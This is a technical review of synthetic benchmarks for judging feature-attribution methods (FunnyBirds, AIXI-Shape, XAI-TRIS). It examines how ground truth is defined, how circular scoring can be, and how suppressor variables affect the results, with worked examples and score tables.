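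The journal version, *Assessing fidelity in xai post-hoc techniques* (2024), again concludes that gradient and backpropagation methods are more accurate than perturbation methods and class activation maps, but noisier. Its stated purpose is to eliminate low-fidelity methods from further research, but the scores are weak evidence for doing so. The best similarity score is only 0.245, and the perturbation methods depend heavily on settings that the 2023 comparison left at their defaults.

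The clearest case is LIME, which the same researchers had chosen earlier in 2023 as the most trustworthy method for checking their ground truth. Their modified version, which hid whole shapes and could try all $2^6=64$ combinations of up to six shapes, reached EMDs below 0.09. In the comparison on textures, the default version ranked near the bottom, with EMDs between 0.39 and 0.46.

### The same labels from a different rule

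Using the formula as model ground truth requires the network to have learned the formula, and not just its outputs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that a network that estimates the function correctly has "necessarily" learned the weights. One of their own tasks is a counterexample. It assigns class 1 when

$$1\cdot n_1-0.5\cdot n_2\ge 0,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of two patterns, for instance circles and squares. AIXI-Shape images contain at most two of each, so the inequality fails only when there are no circles and at least one square. A network could get every label right by checking whether the image contains a circle and, if not, whether it contains a square. It would need neither the weights nor the counts. The formula gives a second circle the same importance as the first, but this network would ignore it.

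Predicting a number is a stricter test, because the network has to produce different outputs for different counts. The linear formula has weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, and with up to two shapes of each kind there are 27 possible combinations of counts. A network that gives the right output for all of them must respond to the number of each shape much as the formula does. It could still recognise a square by its corners alone, so the values for single pixels would remain uncertain.

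Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also compared the ground truth with LIME's explanations. The EMDs between the two were 0.04 to 0.09 when they applied LIME to the formulas themselves, and 0.07 to 0.09 when they applied it to the trained networks. These results are reasonable evidence that removing a shape affects the networks roughly as the formula predicts, because hiding whole shapes on a plain background produces images much like those in the training set. That holds even though the argument looks circular, since they judged LIME reliable partly because it came closer to the ground truth as they increased the number of samples, then judged the ground truth correct because it matched LIME. The results don't test how importance should be distributed within a shape, because LIME gives every pixel of a hidden segment the same value.

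The network's 99% accuracy is the evidence that it follows the formula on the frames. Mamalakis and colleagues chose the very large training set to bring the network close to the formula, and they acknowledge that it remains an approximation. In the image with 270 square pixels and 180 circle pixels, accuracy supports the sign of the squares' contribution more strongly than the sign of the circle's. Erasing the squares changes the correct answer to "circles", so a network that classifies both images correctly must have relied on the squares. Erasing the circle leaves the correct answer at "squares". Under the formula, the network should become more certain, but a network whose score had already levelled off would not, and it would be just as accurate.

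The values of ±1 for single pixels have even less support. Mamalakis and colleagues derive them from a theory of functions of the form

$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_d(x_d),$$

in which each pixel contributes an amount that depends only on its own value. But a white pixel adds 1 if it belongs to a square and subtracts 1 if it belongs to a circle, and only its neighbours show which. The researchers mention this dependence as a reason to use a convolutional network, but it also means that their function doesn't have the required form. The sum is valid for whole frames, each of which contributes its area. Within a frame, the corners might deserve more importance than the sides, because they distinguish a square from a circle.

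### A global weight and a single image

In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended their objection about single cases from Cortez and Embrechts' tables to the earlier image datasets, which Miró-Nicolau had built with other co-authors. The weights are global, but an attribution map needs local importance for one image.

This objection applies to the sine formula but largely not to the linear one, in which every circle adds the same amount in every image. In AIXI-Shape, the researchers rescale counts of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 0.5 and 1. If circles have a weight of 0.55, the first adds $0.55\sin(\pi/4)\approx0.39$ and the second only about 0.16. A single square, with a weight of 0.27, adds about 0.19. In an image with two circles and one square, erasing the square therefore lowers the output more than erasing either circle, although the square's weight is only about half as large. Shapley values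 instead rank each circle above the square, because they split the circles' total evenly and give each 0.275.

For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues replaced the weights with a local measure taken from the trained network. They restricted each input to steps of 0.01 and defined its importance as the change in output when its value drops by one step. The plain gradient reached a similarity of 0.98. LORE, a rule-based method, came second with 0.78, Integrated Gradients scored 0.64, and LIME came last with 0.56. The gradient was almost guaranteed to score well, because the change over such a small step is an estimate of the gradient.

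This measure can also reverse the inputs' order of importance. In Cortez and Embrechts' sum, when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.2$, lowering $x_1$ by one step changes the sum by only about 0.00006, because the sine is almost flat at $x_1=1$. Lowering $x_2$ by one step changes it by about 0.0037. By this measure, $x_2$ is about 60 times as important as $x_1$. Measured from zero, however, $x_1$ contributes 0.5 to the sum and $x_2$ only 0.08, and an explanation that gave exactly those contributions would score badly.

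## Importance measured by removing a part

A formula over the shapes gives the correct explanation only for a network that learned the formula, and classifiers trained on the same data can learn different rules. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) trained five kinds of classifier on a table in which one column's effect on the label reversed whenever a second column changed. Random forests reproduced the reversal in 82% of cases and small neural networks in 74%. In logistic regression and two kinds of boosted trees, the effect almost always disappeared instead of reversing.

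The alternative is to measure importance on the trained network. If $S_j$ is the set of pixels that make up part $j$ of a drawn object, and $x\setminus S_j$ is the same picture drawn without that part, the part's importance is

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j).$$

If a network gives a drawn bird a score of 9 for its class, and 6 after the beak is removed, the beak's importance is the difference, 3. A part whose removal raises the score has negative importance. Every pixel in a part is assigned the importance of the whole part, so the method cannot show which end of the beak mattered.

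The importance measured by removing a part is a ground truth about the model, and it doesn't depend on the network being accurate or having learned the intended rule. Measuring it requires a picture in which the part is missing and nothing else has changed.

### Redrawing the picture

A generator has the data for the whole scene, so it can draw a bird again without its beak and keep the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. That data includes whatever was behind the beak, which someone editing a photograph would have to make up.

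The training set also has to contain incomplete birds, or the score may fall only because the picture is unfamiliar. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five parts at random from each image in half of the FunnyBirds training set. A bird with missing parts can fit several classes, so they treated every class that has all the remaining parts as equally correct. For example, if only the beak and feet remain and three classes have both, the network should give each of those classes a probability of one third.

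The drawback is that the tested networks have been trained to handle missing parts. An ordinary classifier has not, and it might rely on fewer parts.

### The birds and the tests

A FunnyBird has a neutral body and five removable parts. Hesse and colleagues modelled 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which gives 2,592 combinations, and drew 50 of these at random as classes. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly. With all five parts removed, classification was no better than guessing, so the background doesn't reveal the class.

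To compare different kinds of explanation, the researchers convert each one into two simpler things. The first is a number for every part, which for an attribution map is the sum of the values inside the part's mask, slightly widened to include its edges. The second is a list of important parts, those that receive more than a fraction $t$ of the map's total. Six tests then use these:

- The controlled synthetic data check compares the list with the sets of parts that are enough to identify the class, and uses whichever set overlaps it most.
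- The preservation check removes every part that is not on the list and records how often the prediction stays the same.
- The deletion check removes every part on the list and records how often the prediction changes.
- Distractibility penalises a list that includes parts or background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.
- Single deletion is the rank correlation between the map's part values and the measured $g_j$, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no correlation.
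- Target sensitivity explains the same image for two other classes, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird, and checks that each map favours the right pair.

The completeness score is the mean of distractibility and the average of the first three tests. Single deletion is the correctness score, target sensitivity is the contrastivity score, and the overall score is the mean of these three scores. The software picks the $t$ that best balances the completeness tests against distractibility, so the completeness score is a best case. A user without a generator couldn't tune $t$ this way. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, tries values of $t$ from 0.01 to 0.50.

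### Scores for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of method and network. Eighteen of them pair six methods with each of three networks, the convolutional VGG16 and ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Method | Overall: VGG16 | Overall: ResNet-50 | Overall: ViT | Correctness: VGG16 | Correctness: ResNet-50 | Correctness: ViT |
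|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients, signs dropped | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients has the best average over the three networks. Correctness is the weak point throughout. The highest correctness score in the study, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58, and on ResNet-50 the correlations are between 0.06 and 0.18 for every method except LIME. The maps often highlighted the important parts but ranked them in the wrong order.

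Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output as a yes-or-no map with no importance values, so they assigned it zero for both correctness and contrastivity rather than measuring them. They could have used the coefficient that LIME produces for each segment. LIME's completeness scores of 0.86 to 0.91 are close to those of Integrated Gradients.

Grad-CAM's lead of 0.01 on VGG16 means little, because retraining a network changed the overall score by up to 0.039 in the cases tested. Its falls of 0.17 on ResNet-50 and 0.20 on the transformer are much larger. A comparison on only one network would have given a misleading ranking.

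BagNet, a network that classifies small patches of the image separately and combines the results, had the best overall score, 0.90. Its built-in map shows what each patch contributed. Removing a part mostly affects the patches that contain it, so the map's values are, by design, close to the effect of removing each part. A version of LRP for transformers came second with 0.86.

ProtoPNet, which explains a prediction by pointing to similar-looking patches in training images, scored 0.48. Its correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so it tended to rank the parts in reverse order of importance. Hesse and colleagues blame poor localisation. They found that 26.3% of the patches it marked touched no part of the bird, and only 510 of 1,000 contained a part that also appeared in the supposedly similar training patch. But random localisation would give a correlation near zero. The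 negative value may arise because adding up importance over a part's area favours large parts, while the network relied on small ones.

The same effect makes it hard to judge the other correctness scores. A uniform map would rank the parts by size and score above 0.5 on any network that responds more to larger parts. None of the 24 combinations is a null map, so the baseline score is unknown.

*ConEx* (2026) also uses these tests, and earlier in 2026 Domeniconi and colleagues judged other metrics against the overall score. Any fault in the tests therefore affects later work.

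### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the removal formula to three other kinds of data in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework*. The first was images of the birds as white silhouettes on black. This left 47 of the 50 classes, because some had differed only in colour. The second was a series of up to 1,251 numbers for each silhouette, giving the distance from the centre to every point on its outline. The third was a table with three inputs, labelled by whether Cortez and Embrechts' weighted sum of sines exceeds 0.6.

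The classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.89 on silhouettes, 0.63 on series and 0.98 on tables. The researchers argue that the low score on series doesn't matter, because the effect of removing a part is well defined even for a poor classifier.

The table below gives average similarity (SIM) and area under the curve (AUC). This variant of AUC compares relevant locations with randomly chosen ones. T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series.

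| Method | SIM: silhouettes | AUC: silhouettes | SIM: series | AUC: series | SIM: tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
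| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

On silhouettes, LIME ranks last on similarity but first on AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the high AUC to the segmentation step, which separates the white bird from the black background before LIME measures importance. KernelSHAP uses the same segmentation and ranks second. If every part of the bird counts as relevant, a null map that copied the silhouette would score at least as high on AUC. Similarity also depends on how importance is divided among the parts, which LIME does poorly.

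Integrated Gradients has a mean similarity of 0.380 and a standard deviation of 0.430. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, so a spread that wide means that most images scored near 0 or 1. LIME's scores were more consistently mediocre, with a standard deviation of 0.164. Choosing between the two methods would require knowing which images gave Integrated Gradients its near-perfect scores.

Removing a part also isolates its effect less well here than in the original birds. An eye in front of the head is invisible in a silhouette, so drawing the bird without it should change nothing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead set the part's pixels to black, which cuts a hole in the head, and any reaction the model has to the hole counts as the importance of the eye. They also list the body as a part, although Hesse and colleagues never removed it from a training image.

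Removing a tail shortens the outline, so the values for everything after the tail move to earlier positions in the series. The researchers keep the centre fixed, which makes the distances comparable but doesn't prevent this shift. Part of the tail's measured effect may therefore come from the other parts moving. KernelSHAP's similarity of 0.007 probably has a simpler cause. The researchers attribute it to the method treating each point of the series as a separate input, although neighbouring points are closely related.

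### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a network outputs 1 if an image contains at least one cross and 0 otherwise, and the image contains two crosses, A and B. Removing A leaves B, so the output stays at 1 and $g_A=1-1=0$. Likewise, $g_B=0$. The formula gives both crosses zero importance, although removing both changes the output to 0.

Shapley values avoid this by splitting the credit, as they did among the six crosses in Teneggi and colleagues' images. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used this idea to explain single predictions. With two crosses, there are two orders in which to add them to an empty picture:

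$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[f(\{A\})-f(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(\{A,B\})-f(\{B\})\big]=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$$

Cross B also gets one half, and the two values add up to the output.

If the network instead needs both crosses, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has a removal importance of 1 and the total is 2. The Shapley values are still one half each, so they don't distinguish a network that needs both crosses from one for which either is enough. Removing one cross at a time does. When either cross is enough, the removal importances of zero correctly describe the effect of removing one cross. But a tester would be wrong to conclude that the network does not use that cross and mark down a map for highlighting it.

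In FunnyBirds, most of a bird's parts are normally redundant. The 50 classes are drawn at random from 2,592 combinations of parts, so there is about a 94% chance that no other class has the same parts as a given bird apart from the beak. In that case, a perfect classifier would identify the bird with the same certainty after the beak is removed. The chance is about 86% for the tail, which has more variants.

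Hesse and colleagues measure how much the network's raw score for the class changes when a single part is removed. This score can fall while the prediction stays certain, so the parts don't all get an importance of zero. But the ranking then describes how one network happens to spread the evidence it doesn't need across the parts, and an equally accurate network could spread it differently.

The tests can also contradict one another. In the two-cross image, a map that marks both crosses passes the deletion check, because erasing both changes the answer. Distractibility removes one object at a time, so it counts neither cross as important and penalises the same map for marking them. Hesse and colleagues accept that single deletion assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, which real networks may not do. They argue that most attribution maps can't express combinations anyway,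 because they give each feature one number.

### When the known answer repeats the method

The gradient's high score on tables was almost guaranteed, because removal there means lowering one input by a step of $h=0.01$. For a smooth function,

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x-h\,e_j)\approx h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

where $e_j$ is 1 for input $j$ and 0 for the others. Similarity rescales both sets of values to a total of 1, so $h$ cancels out and the two sides are nearly identical. The method drops minus signs, but that makes no difference as long as the output rises with every input, as the weighted sum does. A network that had learned the wrong weights would have given the gradient about the same score.

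The rest of the ranking follows how far each method moves from the input. LORE, which examines a neighbourhood around the row, did better than the four methods that compare the row with zero. An explanation that gave the exact contributions of inputs 1, 0.2 and 0.2 to the weighted sum, measured from zero, would have a similarity of only 0.20.

The small step keeps the altered rows similar to the training data. Three inputs with 101 levels each allow about 1.03 million different rows, and the training set has about 4 million, so it probably contains both the original row and the lowered one. Repeating the test with larger steps would show how much of the gradient's lead comes from using a step of 0.01.

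The problem extends beyond gradients. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model output they examine, and how they summarise the effects. The ground truth $g_j$ can be described by the same three choices, since it redraws the picture, examines the class score and removes one part at a time. A method that makes all three choices the same way must get a perfect score, and a method that shares some of them may have an advantage over one that shares none.

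Ju, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), using a text classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. They compared three ways of estimating a word's importance: deleting it, replacing it with likely alternatives, and padding out the words around it. They then evaluated the methods by altering the input in the same three ways. Higher scores are better.

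| Method | Evaluated by deletion | Evaluated by replacement | Evaluated by padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the word | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Replaces the word | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| Pads the other words | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scored best on the evaluation that resembled it. Ju and colleagues conclude that such a test measures how similar two attribution methods are, not whether either is faithful to the model. Comparing methods against an answer fixed in advance can produce a very different ranking. In *AttributionLab* (2023), Integrated Gradients ranked first of eight methods when the researchers deleted or inserted pixels, but seventh when they compared the attribution maps with masks they had designed.

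Lei You measured the effect on FunnyBirds. Repeating the benchmark's own part removal and scoring each part by the size of the resulting change gave correlations with the ground truth of 0.757 on ResNet-50, 1.000 on VGG16 and 0.983 on the transformer. The ResNet-50 value is probably lower because recording only the size loses the minus signs. RISE, with 6,000 random masks, reached 0.115, 0.452 and 0.576, respectively.

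A separate comparison scored explanations with two removals that differed from those used to produce them. One filled the gap by inpainting, and the other covered it with background texture. Single removal now averaged only 0.324, compared with 0.302 for RISE, which this time used 512 masks. KernelSHAP's score also depended on the removal used for scoring. It had the highest score on ImageNet photographs, 0.447, where the test deletes squares of the image much as KernelSHAP does. On the birds, with the inpainting and texture removals, it scored 0.299, below both RISE and single removal.

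Circularity probably doesn't explain all of this drop. Hesse and colleagues trained their networks on birds with cleanly missing parts, not on inpainted birds, so the second comparison brings back the artefacts that redrawing was meant to avoid. Clean removal is still the better measure of what a part does for the network. Knowing which maps predict the effect of clean removal is useful for photographs, where nobody can redraw the scene, provided that the method under test has not been given the redrawn pictures.

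## When background pixels help without predicting the label

A network can depend on pixels that have no association with the label, because they help it cancel noise in other pixels. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. A patch of wall behind an object in a photograph might be one. It doesn't show what the object is, but it shows how bright the room is, which the network can use to correct the object's brightness. Researchers disagree about whether a correct attribution map should highlight the wall.

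### Two features with shared noise

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, explain the problem with an example that has only two features. The label $Z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$X_1=Z+H_1,\qquad X_2=H_2,$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. $X_2$ is independent of the label, so a classifier that sees only $X_2$ is right half the time. A classifier that sees only $X_1$ does best by answering with its sign. It is right unless the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which gives an accuracy of $\Phi(1)\approx84\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

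Because the two noises are correlated, $X_2$ helps to estimate how much noise $X_1$ contains. A classifier can subtract some multiple $w$ of it:

$$X_1-wX_2=Z+(H_1-wH_2),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(H_1-wH_2)=1-1.6w+w^2$$

The variance is smallest at $w=0.8$, where it is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.6. The best linear weights are therefore proportional to $(1,-0.8)$, and accuracy rises to $\Phi(1/0.6)\approx95\%$.

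The suppressor $X_2$ can even have a larger weight, in absolute value, than $X_1$. If the noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weight of $X_2$ is $-cs_1/s_2$ times that of $X_1$. When $c = 0.8$ and $s_2$ is a tenth of $s_1$, this factor is $-8$.

Across the data, the best classifier's output is uncorrelated with $X_2$, since the covariance of $H_1-0.8H_2$ with $H_2$ is $0.8-0.8=0$. Yet raising $X_2$ by 1 while holding $X_1$ fixed lowers the output by 0.8. In the data, this effect is cancelled because $X_1$ is on average 0.8 higher when $X_2$ is 1 higher. Much of the dispute over suppressors is about whether an explanation should report the zero correlation or the effect of changing $X_2$ alone.

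### Methods that give the suppressor credit

For linear models, Kindermans and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient methods, LRP and Deep Taylor reduce to the weights, so they give $X_2$ credit. According to Haufe and colleagues, Wilming and others proved in 2023 that LIME, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and SHAP also give $X_2$ credit, as do counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the input that would change the prediction. For the input $(1,1)$ and a reference input of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives 1 to $X_1$ and $-0.8$ to $X_2$.

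The result for Shapley values depends on how the method treats missing features. One option is to use the expected label given the known features, which is $\tanh(x_1)$ when only $X_1$ is known and $\tanh((x_1-0.8x_2)/0.36)$ when both are. Learning $X_2$ first doesn't change this expectation, but learning it after $X_1$ lowers the expectation for the input $(1,1)$ from 0.76 to 0.50. $X_2$ therefore gets half of that change, about $-0.13$. One version in the 2023 proofs gave the suppressor a value of zero, but Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that this holds only for that example and a particular approximation.

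Deletion tests don't reveal the problem, because maps that highlight $X_2$ score well on them. If a tester shuffles the values of $X_2$ between cases, the classifier subtracts noise unrelated to $X_1$. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 78%, lower than the 84% it could have reached without $X_2$.

An earlier benchmark by Wilming and colleagues, from 2022, measured the effect on synthetic data with linear models. Many methods gave suppressors a significant share of the importance. The best explanations came from activation patterns, which Haufe and other colleagues had proposed in 2014 for brain imaging. This method multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features:

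$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.36\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the covariance of each feature with the output, which for $X_2$ is zero.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* tests whether suppressors also mislead explanation methods on images and non-linear tasks. Its 64×64-pixel greyscale images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, in the form of a T or an L. Each dataset has 40,000 images, 90% of them for training. In most tasks, the generator adds the shape to the background:

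$$x=\alpha\,R(Ha)+(1-\alpha)\,G\eta$$

Here $a$ is the shape and $H$ slightly blurs its edges. $R$ moves and rotates the shape in one task and does nothing in the others. $\eta$ is the background and $G$ is an optional smoothing filter. The generator first scales the shapes and backgrounds to the same overall size across the dataset, so $\alpha$ sets the strength of the signal. There are four tasks:

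- **Linear:** images of one class have a T near the top left, and images of the other have an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes and positions are the same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it, so $x=(1-\alpha R(Ha))\,G\eta$, pixel by pixel.
- **Moved and rotated:** the T or L can be anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations, and has smaller blocks.
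- **Exclusive-or:** every image contains both shapes in fixed positions, and each shape is either added to the background or subtracted from it. In one class both shapes have the same sign, and in the other they have opposite signs.

The mask contains the shape and its blurred edge. In the linear and multiplicative tasks it covers both positions, because a missing T is as informative as an L.

The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a greyscale ImageNet photograph. In white noise, every pixel varies independently, so a pixel outside the shape gives no information about the noise on the shape. The smoothing filter, which has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, makes nearby pixels share noise. Away from the image borders, the correlation between two noise pixels at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/400}$. At 10 pixels it is 0.78, almost the same as in the two-feature example. A background pixel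 next to the tetromino can therefore serve as a suppressor, like $X_2$.

The researchers trained a linear classifier (logistic regression), a multilayer perceptron with four fully connected layers, and a convolutional network. They chose $\alpha$ for each task and background so that average test accuracy was at least 80%. The table gives the accuracies, with $\alpha$ in brackets.

| Task | Model | White noise | Smoothed noise | ImageNet |
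|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 89.7% (0.03) | 100.0% (0.02) | 87.5% (0.1) |
| Linear | Perceptron | 87.9% (0.03) | 100.0% (0.02) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Linear | Convolutional | 90.1% (0.03) | 99.9% (0.02) | 93.9% (0.1) |
| Multiplicative | Perceptron | 85.8% (0.64) | 89.2% (0.04) | 91.2% (0.3) |
| Multiplicative | Convolutional | 100.0% (0.64) | 98.5% (0.04) | 91.3% (0.3) |
| Moved and rotated | Perceptron | 88.9% (0.575) | 99.5% (0.375) | 92.0% (0.6) |
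| Moved and rotated | Convolutional | 100.0% (0.575) | 100.0% (0.375) | 99.9% (0.6) |
| Exclusive-or | Perceptron | 99.9% (0.1) | 100.0% (0.1) | 99.9% (0.2) |
| Exclusive-or | Convolutional | 100.0% (0.1) | 100.0% (0.1) | 100.0% (0.2) |

On the linear task, the linear classifier improved from 89.7% to 100% when the noise was smooth, even though the signal was weaker. This suggests it cancelled shared noise. It could have done so using only pixels inside the mask, because the mask includes the shape's blurred edge, which has the same noise but less of the signal.

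### An edge filter beats most methods

The comparison covers sixteen explanation methods. Nine are the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM, Deconvnet, DeepLIFT, LRP, Deep Taylor and LIME. Four more estimate Shapley values in different ways. The last three are PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend activation patterns to neural networks, and permutation feature importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the prediction error grows. Methods that needed a reference input used zeros. The four null maps are random noise, the image with negative values set to zero, and two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace.

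The researchers took the absolute values of the maps and scored them by earth mover's distance, mass accuracy and rank accuracy. The 2024 version in the journal *Machine Learning* shows the scores as box plots without printing the medians. No method scores best throughout.

Most scores were lower on smoothed noise than on white noise. The drop was clearest for mass accuracy in the moved-and-rotated task. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every explanation method in the moved-and-rotated and exclusive-or tasks. In the moved-and-rotated task, it had the best earth mover's score for the perceptron and nearly the best for the convolutional network.

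This is partly because the Laplace filter compares each pixel with its neighbours, which removes smooth noise much as $X_1-0.8X_2$ does and leaves a strong response only at the edges of the shape. If a network makes the same comparison, its gradient is non-zero at every pixel used in the subtraction, including neighbours outside the shape, whereas the filter's map shows only the result. The shapes are also easy for the filter to pick out because their edges are much sharper than those in the smoothed background.

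PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on exclusive-or, although the researchers left out the convolutional network there because the version these methods required was hard to train. Both methods learn the typical appearance of the shapes, which suits a task where the shapes stay in the same place, and they did worse when the shape moved. LIME rarely produced a meaningful map at this image size but did better on an 8×8 version of the benchmark.

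In the moved-and-rotated task with smoothed noise, explanations also scored much better for the convolutional network than for the perceptron, even though both networks were at least 99.5% accurate. The researchers advise caution about this task because it needed a strong signal, which makes the shapes stand out more than objects usually do in real images.

The drop from white to smoothed noise may not be due to suppressors alone, because $\alpha$ often changed as well. In the moved-and-rotated task, for example, $\alpha$ fell from 0.575 to 0.375. A later experiment in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* avoided this problem by keeping $\alpha$ at 0.2 in an 8×8 exclusive-or task while gradually replacing white noise with smoothed noise. As the share of smoothed noise grew, scores fell for every method except PatternLocal, the paper's own method.

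These scores are lower because more of the importance fell outside the mask. That is an error only if the explanation should exclude background pixels that the network uses to cancel noise.

### Should a suppressor count as important?

*XAI-TRIS* counts a feature as important only if it is associated with the label, either statistically or by construction. Haufe and colleagues call statistical association a minimal requirement for importance in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

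Their best argument is that people use explanations to learn about the world, and a suppressor misleads them. Martin and Haufe give an example in which a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes. A reading of 125 after 30 grams of carbohydrate means an 81% chance of diabetes. After 100 grams, the same reading is exactly what a healthy patient would have on average, and the chance is close to zero. A good model must therefore lower its estimate as $C$ rises, and Shapley values give large breakfasts negative importance. Someone who read this as a medical finding would conclude that a large breakfast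 protects against diabetes.

Haufe and colleagues describe similar risks elsewhere. If a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, a model may still use age to correct for its normal effect on blood pressure. A doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease might then reject a good model because its explanation highlights age. Likewise, when an explanation gives gender high importance, the model may be using gender to remove gender-related differences from other features rather than as evidence for its answer.

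The opposing view is that the model uses these features, so an accurate description must include them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017, made a version of this an axiom. It requires a feature to get non-zero importance if an input and the reference input differ only in that feature and the model gives them different outputs. In the two-feature example, the classifier's output is $-0.8$ for the input $(0,1)$ and 0 for the reference $(0,0)$, so an explanation that gives $X_2$ zero importance breaks the axiom. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as meaningful sanity checks but argue that they don't define a correct explanation.

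Finding faults is a strong reason to include $X_2$ in an explanation. Suppose the sensor that measures $X_2$ breaks and reads 5 too high. The classifier's output falls by 4, so it predicts $-1$ almost every time and its accuracy drops to 50%. An engineer whose explanation showed only $X_1$ would inspect the wrong sensor. Haufe and colleagues object that changing $X_2$ alone produces data that the original process would never generate, so the model's response to it doesn't help us understand the model. That is a good objection to cutting holes in photographs, but a weak one here, because sensors break and lighting changes after a model goes into use.

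The two sides are answering different questions. A doctor looking for measurements associated with diabetes wouldn't include breakfast, but an engineer looking for inputs that can change the output would. A tetromino mask is a fair test of the claim that a method finds features associated with the label. If the claim is that the method shows what the network relied on, the mask can penalise correct maps, and *XAI-TRIS* doesn't measure how much each network relied on the background.

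The association criterion also has a problem with the exclusive-or task. Each shape is lighter than the background in half the images of both classes, so only the combination of the two shapes is associated with the label, and no single pixel is. *XAI-TRIS* still counts both shapes as important because they determine the class by construction. But if association in combination with other features is enough, $X_2$ also counts as important, since it improves predictions when combined with $X_1$.

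Martin and Haufe accept that testing features one at a time is not enough. In their example, the label is the product of two independent features, and neither feature alone is associated with the label. This is true if the features are $+1$ or $-1$, but the paper's notation implies 0 or 1, in which case each feature would be associated with the label. Martin and Haufe conclude that separating suppressors from informative features requires knowing what causes what.

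### Methods built to reject suppressors

The simplest remedy is to relate each feature to the label separately, which gives $X_2$ a score of zero. Martin and Haufe describe a 2025 proposal of this kind for additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. This approach would also give a score of zero to every pixel in the exclusive-or task.

PatternLocal, by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, applies activation patterns to a small region around the input. It first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near the image, as LIME does, which produces weights $w$. It then takes the training images, gives more weight to those close to the image being explained, and calculates the linear model's output $\tilde y=w^\top h(x)$ for each, where $h(x)$ is the image or a simplified version of it, such as a list of segments. The importance of each feature is its weighted covariance with that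 output:

$$a=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_\Pi[h(x),\tilde y]}{\operatorname{Var}_\Pi[\tilde y]+\lambda}$$

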